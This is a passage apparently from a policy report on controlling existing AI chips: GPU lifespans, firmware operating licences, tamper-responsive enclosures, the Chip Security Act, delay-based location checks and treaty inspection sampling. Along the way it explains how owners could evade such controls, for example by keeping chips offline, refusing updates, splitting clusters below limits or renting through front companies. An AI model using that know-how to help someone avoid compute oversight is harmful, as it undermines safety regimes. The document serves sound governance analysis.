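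Cloud companies do eventually remove old GPUs. Microsoft withdrew its main V100 rental service in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launching it. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical time from shipment to decommissioning at only about three years, in line with the usual warranty. That may be true of some operators, but it doesn't match how long Microsoft, Amazon and Jean Zay have kept V100s in service.

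A chip's rental income can change quickly. An H100 cost roughly $8 an hour to rent in 2023 and between $2 and $3 on many services by 2025, a fall that supports Burry's case. Demand then picked up, and in January 2026 Amazon raised the price of some reserved H200 capacity by about 15%.

### V100s for sixty dollars

Cao and colleagues report that by March 2026 a used V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory cost about $60 when bought in bulk, down from $10,000 at launch. The 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900, while a used H100 still sold for about $18,500. They fitted a curve to the V100 and A100 prices and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The curve fits almost perfectly, but it is based on few data points. A rule that made new chips harder to obtain could also reverse the trend.

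They also bought used chips, assembling 128 V100s in 2024 with second-hand processors, motherboards and network cards for $32,000. The same parts would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. They stress-tested the GPUs first, rejected the unsuitable ones, kept 10% more than they needed as spares, and ran the cluster for a year.

Each V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 128 of them come to just over 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone can therefore buy a cluster that exceeds the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, and it would cost as much as a family car rather than the roughly $500,000 that sixteen new H100s cost.

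The old cluster is a poor substitute for some purposes. Figures in *DumpsterCluster* imply that it can generate about 224,000 tokens a second with a model of 8 billion parameters, which matches the output of seven or eight H100s. With a model of 70 billion parameters, it generates only about 1,500 tokens a second, less than a tenth of the output of eight H100s. The researchers had to spread the larger model over a chain of up to 80 GPUs, each processing about one layer and passing its results to the next.

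### Why an owner without new chips keeps old ones

Old chips use more electricity for the same work. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, so running 128 of them at full power for a year would use about $34,000 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling. That is more than the whole cluster cost to buy. Sixteen H100s, with nearly the same raw speed, would use about $10,000 of electricity a year.

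A saving of $24,000 a year wouldn't by itself persuade a buyer to choose H100s, since it would take about 20 years to cover the difference in price. A cloud company has a further reason to replace V100s because its power and floor space are limited. Replacing them with B200s gives it about six times as much computation from the same amount of electricity. Each year it keeps the V100s, it gives up the income it could have earned from B200s in their place.

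If new rules required a control in every new chip, an owner who wanted to do something the control would prevent couldn't switch to a newer chip, however efficient it was. The only alternative to the old chip would be no unrestricted chip at all, and an electricity bill of $34,000 is small for a well-funded covert project. The same applies to a company under export controls or a dissident group that can't buy openly. Such owners would have strong reason to keep the fans clean, hold spares, and strip broken servers for parts.

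For this reason, the ages at which cloud companies retire chips are a poor guide to how long unrestricted hardware would last under a regime. Failure rates and the owner's ability to make repairs are more relevant. The regime could make old chips more expensive to run by raising electricity prices or inspecting large electricity users, but Cao and colleagues note that old GPUs can be worthwhile where power is cheap, and a cluster of this size uses about as much electricity as a few dozen homes.

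Some owners would give up their chips sooner. A university that is happy to use chips with controls doesn't need to keep its old ones and might sell them. The old chips would then go to whoever most values the lack of controls.

### How long a design trains the largest models

A working chip can still be too slow for the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using each chip design for these runs. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, and measured the time from a design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It excluded gaming cards, and any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still train more frontier models on it.

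The median was 3.9 years for the five remaining designs from the V100 onwards, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for seven older designs. Companies once trained on a wider variety of chips, and they typically used an older design to train only two frontier models, compared with about nine for a newer one.

The sample has only five designs, and it leaves out those still in use, which may include the ones that will last longest. But the measured spans are also slightly too long, because companies often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. The researchers couldn't identify the chips used to train some models, though they judge that only nine of these cases could affect the result.

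The 3.9 years is counted from a design's release, so a company that buys an A100 two years after that gets perhaps two years of frontier training from it. Old designs stay in use longer for smaller models. When the researchers included all the models they class as notable, one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release, although the median fell to 2.1 years because many of the added designs were never popular.

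Old chips drop out of frontier training after about four years because faster designs arrive and the largest runs grow, but they remain as fast as before. A V100 that was useful for training a given model in 2019 can still train that model. Waiting four years for unrestricted chips to become outdated may therefore be enough for a ruler who only has to outpace challengers, but not for a treaty that forbids a fixed level of capability.

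### When Nvidia stops writing software

An Nvidia GPU needs a driver, which lets the operating system control it, and usually CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Nvidia eventually stops supporting old generations in both. CUDA 12, released in December 2022, dropped support for the ten-year-old generation used in Titan. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped three more generations, including those used in the V100 and in the GTX 10 series of gaming cards from 2016. Nvidia released the last regular driver for those gaming cards in October 2025 and plans to provide security fixes until October 2028.

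The GPUs keep working after updates end. Owners can keep the old driver and CUDA 12, and programs written for them still run. Open-source developers can also maintain versions of their software for old hardware. Owners mostly lose convenience and speed. New releases of AI software may not run on the old platform, and some of the fastest routines never supported these chips. FlashAttention-2, which speeds up a central step in language models, needs a GPU at least as recent as the A100. A security flaw found after the last update will stay unpatched, though this matters less on a machine kept offline.

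Cao and colleagues got around some of these limits by writing their own program to run models on V100s. A small team of engineers could do the same, though few households could. Once anyone published such a program, others would only need to install it.

The end of support also removes a possible way to add controls. Owners who no longer get anything useful from Nvidia's updates have little reason to install one, and Nvidia would have to resume work on a product it had stopped supporting.

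### Servers, PCs and gaming cards

Ordinary servers have about the same lifespan as companies assume for AI servers in their accounts. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) gives five years as typical for data-centre server components. That is a planning figure, and many servers go to a second owner afterwards.

Sales figures give a rough estimate of the average life of a PC. In a steady market, the number of machines in use equals annual sales multiplied by average life. Manufacturers ship about 250 million PCs a year, so Microsoft's count of 1.4 billion active Windows devices implies an average life of five to six years. Including offline PCs would probably raise that estimate a little.

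Many PCs last well beyond the average. In November 2025, shortly after Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, estimated that about 500 million PCs still in use could not run its successor, Windows 11. That version excludes most processors released before late 2017, so many of these PCs must have been at least seven years old.

Gaming cards seem to last as long. Nvidia's GTX 1060, released in 2016, was still the most common graphics card among users of the games service Steam until late 2022. Cards in homes also undergo less wear than those in data centres, since most people play for only a few hours a day. When owners upgrade, they often give the old card to a relative or sell it online, and the new owner may use it for several more years.

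## Engineering studies of adding controls after sale

If old chips can run for a decade, an authority that wants control sooner has to collect them or alter them where they are. Engineers have worked out several ways to alter them, though mostly in theory so far. The options depend on which parts of a chip can still be changed after it leaves the factory.

### What can change after manufacture

A chip's circuits are permanent, and so is the first code it runs at start-up, which the maker builds into the silicon. Firmware can be replaced because it sits in rewritable memory, but on recent AI chips a start-up check called secure boot blocks any firmware without the maker's digital signature. The maker produces the signature with a secret key, and the chip checks it with a matching public key. Nvidia can therefore issue new firmware for an H100 it sold three years ago, but the chip won't run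 firmware written by its owner or a government unless Nvidia signs it.

Drivers and other programs on the server are much easier to replace, so they are a poor place to put controls. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that software can still help a developer prove what a chip has done, because security circuits in some processors can sign a record of the programs they load. But an owner who doesn't want to prove anything can run different software.

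### Petrie's licence, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest operating licence he could devise for chips already in use. A regulator issues each licence as a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. The new firmware contains the matching public key, and the maker's signature on that firmware stops an owner from substituting a different key.

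A chip with this firmware then goes through the following steps:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If any check fails, the chip reports that it needs a licence and does no computing.
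4. If every check succeeds, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a usage counter.
5. The counter falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. In its product brief for one version of the H100, Nvidia gives a base speed of 1,125 MHz and a maximum of 1,755 MHz. At 1.7 GHz, close to the maximum, the licence lasts about a week:

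10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) = 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

At the base speed the licence would last just over ten days, but the chip would do no more work in total than at a higher speed. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip spends in use. But they don't show what the chip is computing, so a chatbot service and a forbidden training run would use up the licence at the same rate. The regulator would need other grounds for deciding who should get a licence.

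The need for a permanent record of used licences may limit the scheme in practice. Petrie suggests keeping the record in the chip's one-time fuses, which can each be changed only once, but he thinks there may be only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence used one fuse, 100 spare fuses would run out in less than two years. For them to last six years, each licence would have to cover about three weeks. Restarts would use up licences faster, because in the basic design a chip loses any unused allowance when it powers down. A chip without enough secure memory could instead produce a new request containing a random number each time it starts, which the regulator would sign.

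Licences can be sent by any route, even email, so the design also works for chips that never go online. In an emergency the regulator would stop issuing licences, and chips on weekly licences would halt within days. An owner could prepare by saving up licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes requiring *attestation*, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. Here the statement would also show that the owner has used the previous licences.

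Issuing weekly licences for all 9.5 million Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's sales count would require about 16 signatures a second, which one server could easily handle. Checking the applications would take far more effort.

### The chips that could accept it

Petrie's design requires three features to be built into the chip at the factory. The first is firmware verification, the signature check described above. The second is *rollback protection*, a one-way counter that stops the chip from loading firmware older than a set version. Without it, an owner could reinstall the old, unrestricted firmware, which still has a valid signature. The third is secure memory to hold the chip's identity and the record of used licences. This memory must keep its contents without power and be hard for the owner to rewrite.

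The H100 appears to have signature checks, rollback protection and secure memory. Petrie relies on an Nvidia product brief for the first two and infers the third because the chip must keep its rollback counter somewhere. He could not establish how much of that memory is free.

The previous generation, the A100, also looks suitable. Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publishing arm, lists secure boot and rollback protection for the A100 even on boards sold without a separate security chip called the CEC. Nvidia confirmed in a customer notice that data-centre boards without the CEC keep these features. However, those boards cannot provide firmware attestation or receive "out-of-band" firmware updates, which bypass the server's operating system. They also lack key revocation, which allows a chip to stop trusting a signing key that has leaked. Petrie rates attestation as only moderately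 important, but it may matter more for chips already sold, because without it a regulator would need an inspector to confirm that the owner had installed the update.

There is less public information about other makers. CNAS says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, but it does not break this down by generation. Intel has at least shown that customers will accept something similar by selling Intel On Demand, which controls access to processor features. Ansari reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, compared Intel On Demand to their own licensing scheme, in which a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal speed.

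If Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have kept the H100's security features, as seems likely, the design could work on most of the Nvidia chips in Epoch's count. Nvidia's chips make up 11.4 million H100-equivalents in that count, or 63% of the total for all makers. Google and Amazon could presumably develop something similar for the chips they design and run themselves. It is less clear whether V100s and older gaming cards, the chips a small group can most easily afford, could support a licence.

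*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about the whole approach. It warns that controls on the AI chip itself will probably have "irreparable design flaws" without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. Nvidia's GPUs have no dedicated security module and rely on a processor that also does other jobs. However, the paper says the existing security might be good enough.

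Petrie accepts that someone with physical access could defeat a firmware lock, but argues that this might take expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty would reassure a treaty body looking for hidden data centres more than a ruler worried about a dissident group with a dozen GPUs. A flaw in the firmware itself would be worse, since one method could then unlock every chip that still accepts that version. Petrie therefore wants each version tested by outside experts before release, and rewards offered to anyone who reports a flaw privately.

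### The owner has to install it

The main obstacle is that someone has to install the new firmware on each chip. A chip kept offline with its original firmware has no counter, needs no licence, and will keep working as before. Location checks delivered as software have the same problem.

Installation must also raise the rollback counter, or the owner could reverse the update. The regulator can then enforce later updates more easily. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could state the oldest firmware version it will work with, so a chip would soon stop running if its owner skipped a later update. But this only works on chips that already require licences, so it gives an owner who has refused the first update no reason to accept it.

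Petrie proposes three ways to get owners to update their chips. The government could require the update by law. If it can't, it could grant easy approval of future chip purchases under American export rules only to owners who update. The maker could also refuse to honour the warranty on chips that run old firmware.

A large American cloud company would probably comply with a legal duty. Its data centres are easy to find, a court can fine it, and its competitors would face the same rule. The purchasing condition would give it another reason to comply, though export approval matters only for its data centres abroad unless the government applied a similar condition to domestic sales. The warranty is a weaker incentive, since warranties usually last about three years and many A100s are older. The company would worry that a regulator's mistake could stop its customers' work. Five American companies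 own 71% of the world's AI capacity, so a law covering them could bring most of it under licence if their chips can take the update.

Whether a foreign state would accept the update depends on what it wants. One that hopes to buy more Nvidia chips, and has no good alternative, might accept it to keep its supply. A state that American export controls already exclude has no such purchases to lose, can't be compelled by American law, and can hardly make a warranty claim on smuggled chips. A treaty could bind it legally, but the state would then have to let foreigners decide whether its computers run. Ansari considers this political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical ones. Petrie's suggestion that several regulators should have to sign each licence might help, because no single government could then issue one alone, but it would not reassure a state that expected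 the others to jointly withhold their signatures.

None of the incentives works well on households. Buying a gaming card in a shop doesn't require export approval, and a warranty is an incentive only until it expires. A legal duty would be hard to enforce without a register, and even law-abiding owners might never hear about the update. CNAS recommends using on-chip controls mainly on data-centre chips, with limited ones on consumer GPUs if export rules come to cover them. Most households would not be affected under this approach.

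Partial compliance could still leave a lot of unrestricted hardware. If owners updated 99% of Nvidia's capacity in Epoch's count, the remaining 1% would be 114,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a developer typically uses for one of the largest training runs. These chips would be little use for such a run if they were scattered among owners who had simply neglected to update them, but some owners would have refused the update because they wanted to do what the licence was meant to prevent.

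### Adding hardware to existing servers

Another approach is to attach a separate device to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that would monitor the chip's work and sign reports about it. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the system would erase the secret keys inside. It could also be set to destroy the chip. Manufacturers could build flexHEG into new chips, but Petrie and Aarne also look at how to fit it to existing ones, which they think may be especially important for countries that aren't allowed to buy the newest Nvidia chips.

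The simplest way to add a guarantee processor is to plug it into a spare slot. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, has trays with eight storage drive slots each, some of which may be empty. A device in one of these slots could perhaps read the GPU's memory directly. However, the data would pass through other components, where a sophisticated owner might falsify it.

Technicians could also replace a server's management module. Many servers have one to monitor things like power use, and in some designs it is a plug-in board. Replacing it would hardly affect performance, but the main flow of data doesn't pass through the module, so its readings may be easier to fake.

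Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace or reprogram the network card, which carries data between servers. A large training run must send huge amounts of data through these cards. Amazon already fits its own network cards in some Nvidia systems. A modified card could record which chips were working together and block forbidden connections. But if it only monitored network traffic, it would not detect work that fits inside one server, such as running a chatbot. Replacing the cards would also be expensive for large cloud companies, which have built their own networking and security systems around their current ones.

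An owner could get around any of these devices by moving the GPU to an ordinary server, so the proposal needs an enclosure. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. Seals and round-the-clock cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material might be enough, and data centres usually have cameras already. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure disables the chip before the intruder can use it. A treaty would need this kind if a state might openly break its promises, since a broken seal would not stop that state. Engineers could add the disabling parts to some existing boards, but other versions depend on fuses inside the chip that only the manufacturer can include. Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

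Enclosures must allow for cooling and repairs. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must flow through the enclosure without leaving a gap that an intruder could use. Repairs may be an even bigger problem. If 4% of GPUs failed each year, about the rate in the older batch on the Titan supercomputer, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about three a year, and about 95% of racks would have at least one failure. Operators would have to include spare GPUs or let inspectors supervise each repair. Sealing each tray of four separately would reduce the disruption, since only about 15% of trays would have a failure in a given year, but it would mean building and checking 18 times as many enclosures.

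Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data-centre owners would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. For a $600,000 B200 server, 5% is $30,000, which might pay for a fairly elaborate enclosure. A used V100 costs about $60, so almost any enclosure would cost more than the chip. An authority would probably do better to buy the old chips and destroy them.

Someone also has to open the server to install these parts, so an owner can refuse them as easily as a firmware update. The authority can inspect the server to see whether they are there, without relying on data from the chip, but nobody would inspect a home PC.

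### Off-switches that need new chips

The most secure designs have to be built into new chips, so they do not help with existing hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through each chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential operation, such as directing data or adding numbers. It has no usage allowance when the chip powers on, so it blocks the operation until it receives a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them, whereas a single weakness might be enough to defeat a firmware licence.

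Each of these circuits needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie's main aim is to stop a covert project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats an open attempt by a state as a harder case. Nobody can add these circuits to a finished chip, so they could not restrict the H100s already in use.

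Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing chips down by degrees rather than switching them off. In simulations of an A100, they restricted parts of the memory system, such as the cache that holds data the chip is about to reuse. Cutting one of these resources to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80% on some AI tasks. Most of their controls would again need new circuits. Lowering clock speeds was also effective, but it slows all the chip's work, not just AI. GPUs can already change their clock speeds, so new firmware might impose this limit on old chips, although the study did not test that.

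### How long development would take

Published estimates range from a few months for firmware to nearly eight years for new chips.

| Approach | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licence delivered by firmware update | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a robust version, 12 to deploy | Petrie |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
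| FlexHEG added by firmware or retrofit, if this proves straightforward | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| New chips with stronger security, including time to spread through the stock | 2–5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| FlexHEG built into new chips, until older ones no longer train frontier models | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

The firmware estimate is the least certain relative to its length. Petrie calls it rough because the details of the chips are secret. He reasons that the programming should be simpler than for Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because licensing doesn't require detecting what the chip is doing. His estimate of 12 months also assumes the best case, in which owners cooperate. Two years later, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cited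 an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes.

FlexHEG would be a much larger project. Petrie and Aarne divide it into four parts and estimate the staff needed for each. The estimates total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts into a working system. Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030.

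Work on firmware would still be useful if better hardware came later. Petrie designed his licences so that new chips could use the same format. A regulator could therefore set up its offices, keys and application process while engineers were still working on the hardware, and find out how many owners were willing to install the firmware update.

The longest estimate in the table combines one to four years to change the leading chip designs with another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier training, though those chips would still work. Petrie and Aarne also note that the wait would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones. A treaty that restricted AI development would probably slow that growth.

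## Bills, company programmes and treaty drafts on chips already sold

By late 2026, governments and chip makers were starting to put some of these ideas into practice. The American measures mostly aim to keep advanced chips out of China, a narrower goal than limiting AI development. But they show how lawmakers treat hardware that has already left the factory, and how much they are willing to require of its owners.

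### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require companies to verify that exported AI chips stay where they are supposed to be. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced it in May 2025. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November 2026, the Senate's version included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, Eastland reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to keep it in the final bill with few changes (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 4 December, the Act was likely to become law, but Congress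 had not yet published the bill's final text or voted on it.

In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) proposed in June to add a detailed version of the Act to the House's defence bill. This version covers chips and computers in certain export-control categories, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, CPUs and network switches.

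Those categories also leave out some older data-centre chips. American export rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An A100 scores about 5,000, just above the main threshold of 4,800, while a V100 scores 2,000. The rules also cover some slower chips with high performance for their area, but the V100 does not appear to meet that criterion either. The Act would therefore probably not apply to shipping the used V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues built, although the draft treaty would cover it.

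### Whether it reaches chips sold earlier

Huizenga's text has no clause about chips sold before the Act takes effect. It requires a chip to have a tracking mechanism when someone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A Malaysian cloud company that bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 would not have to add a mechanism if it kept them where they are. If it sold them to another Malaysian company in 2028, the sale would seem to count as a transfer, and the chips would then need one.

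The Act would therefore reach older chips abroad gradually, as they are resold. Resale is a sensible time to check chips because that is when a regulator is most likely to lose track of them. But the check depends on the seller reporting the sale or at least obeying the rule, which smugglers wouldn't do.

The Act's requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI capacity added since 2022 is there, so the Act could cover at most the other 28%, and some of that is chips China made for itself. The exemption makes sense in a law against smuggling, but a government that wanted to restrict AI development everywhere would have to start with the chips in the United States.

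The Commerce Department could also keep a record of where covered chips are and who uses them. It could check the location of any chip that "has been exported", wording that appears to include past exports. Its power to demand information for the record is narrower, because it applies to people involved with chips "being exported". The department could therefore list an H100 sold in 2024, but it might struggle under this Act to make the owner provide information.

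The record is optional, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it to verify compliance. She says she has no legal training, but her argument is good because it is much easier to record a buyer's name at the time of sale than to trace the buyer after the chips have passed through two dealers.

### What counts as a security mechanism

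The Act does not require changes to every chip. The department could accept periodic inspections, or signed assurances from an American company that it still controls the chips. It could also require software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a server. An inspector can count chips of any age, so an A100 could comply without new firmware.

Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an owner with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The department could require surprise inspections in its regulations, since the text does not prohibit them.

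The timetable has also slowed. The bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 gave the department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips, while the June 2026 text gives it a year. The department must study stronger mechanisms within two years and may require them up to two years after finishing that study, which could be four years after the Act becomes law. It may also waive any requirement that would unduly burden American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

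A year matters because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, world capacity would pass 100 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2027. Companies could export many chips during that year without any of the required mechanisms, and the duty would then apply to those chips only if they changed hands.

### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

In a location check based on signal delay, a "landmark server" at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. The signature proves which chip replied. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

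Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending the message. The signal can have spent no more than 3 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away:

6 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 600 kilometres

Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds by fibre or nearly 13 by radio, so the 6-millisecond reply cannot have come from China.

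An owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear further away, but cannot make it appear closer. Passing messages through a computer in Malaysia to a chip in China wouldn't help, because the signal would still have to make the whole journey. To fake a closer location, the owner would need to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server, which is a much harder attack.

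A late reply pins down the chip's location less tightly, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The network may be busy, or the chip may be slow to produce its signature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Light in fibre travels that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so this precision would require a server close to the data centre and very little other delay. Telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China requires much less precision.

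According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed worldwide, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little compared with the value of the chips. The institute's researchers also suggest that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out.

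### Whether it is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act and once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

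Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks, so it works on at least some chips already sold. It has not been tested over several years on millions of chips, with owners who may not want it to work. Some A100 boards may be harder to include because they lack firmware attestation.

The method also needs a network connection. A chip kept offline sends no reply, so the regulator learns only that it is missing. The regulator may know who bought the chip and where it last responded, which is a useful start for an investigation, but a chip moved to a hidden data centre will keep working.

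### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Act would locate chips but not disable them. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was preparing a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. His paper *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* also called for "collaborative GPU licensing" and circuits that prove a chip's location. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking.

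Foster's bill would face the same problem with old chips as Petrie's firmware licence, which works only if the owner installs it. The bill could make it illegal to run a chip without the update, but someone would still have to find the owners who refused. Records kept under the Chip Security Act would help find them, at least for chips abroad.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers to monitor the health of their GPUs and keep an inventory. It can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. TRT World reported that the feature would be optional and would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation. Nvidia was looking at ways to support the two previous generations, which include the H100 and A100.

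On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI-focused cloud companies to use the program, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Nvidia's figure of 100,000 is about 1% of the 9.5 million Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's sales count. It is a count of individual GPUs, so it can't be compared directly with estimates in H100-equivalents. If all 100,000 were B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would supply 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of a world total of 40 million. If they were all H100s, the share would be 0.25%.

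Coverage could increase quickly under the new requirement. A cloud company that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to install a free program, and it may not mind running it on the chips it already owns. The requirement puts less pressure on a company that has stopped buying, and none on a buyer of smuggled chips. Customers who volunteered for the program before November were probably among the least likely to be hiding anything.

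Nvidia may have been reluctant to go further because it considers smuggling a minor problem. In October it said the diversion that authorities and reporters had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's median estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of that capacity, though the estimate includes undetected smuggling.

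### Controlling rentals

A government can also restrict the use of old chips without altering them, by regulating the companies that rent them out. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in data centres outside China. The developers had been renting this computing power legally, even though they couldn't buy the chips.

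A rule about renting could cover an A100 from 2021 as well as a new Blackwell, because it applies no matter when the cloud company bought its hardware. This may be the quickest way to control a large part of the existing stock, since so much of it belongs to companies that rent it out. However, the cloud company has to know who its customers really are, and a Chinese developer could rent through a front company in a third country. The rule also would not cover an owner who runs its own chips in its own building.

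### Treaty drafts and monitoring proposals

The treaty proposals concentrate on large groups of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, no matter when its owner bought the chips. This duty is much broader than the one in the Chip Security Act, since it would apply in the United States as well as abroad, and even to owners who never sell their hardware. The draft would not cover household computers unless someone gathered enough of them to exceed the limit.

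An owner might try to get below that limit by splitting up a cluster. If the university laboratory with 64 older GPUs moved half of them to a separate site, each group would be below the draft's limits on both memory and speed. Inspectors would then have to visit both sites, or see their network traffic, to make sure that the two groups were not working together over a network.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a different kind of monitoring, meant to let governments check compliance with agreed rules on large training runs. Firmware on each data-centre chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the neural network in its memory, in a form that keeps the network confidential. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to show how it produced that snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check their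 snapshots against the developer's account.

A random sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and is secretly using 1% of them for a forbidden run. If the inspectors pick 230 at random, the chance that they miss all the offending chips is:

0.99^230 = about 0.10

Inspectors would therefore have a 90% chance of finding at least one offending chip. If the run used only 1,000 of the million chips, they would need to examine about 2,300 for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors always detect an offending chip when they examine it, and that its owner can't swap it for another one first.

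Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit's proposal includes tracking chips from the factory to prevent anyone from secretly accumulating a large number. This works well for new chips, but many existing chips have no known owner. Someone would have to declare these and install the recording firmware before inspectors could sample them.

Shavit leaves governments to decide how large a training run must be before the rules apply, and his paper is a technical design that sets no legal deadline for registering chips. The design targets specialised chips in data centres, so it would not monitor home computers. Both the treaty draft and Shavit's design would therefore leave some hardware outside the regime.

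### China's order to remove foreign chips

China has gone further than the United States in one respect, by ordering some owners to remove chips they had already installed. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion.

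The order was fairly easy to enforce because the state was paying for the buildings. It also mainly affected the owners with the least to lose, since an unfinished data centre has few users to disrupt. The reported order did not cover private projects without state money, and it was not a general recall of foreign chips already running.

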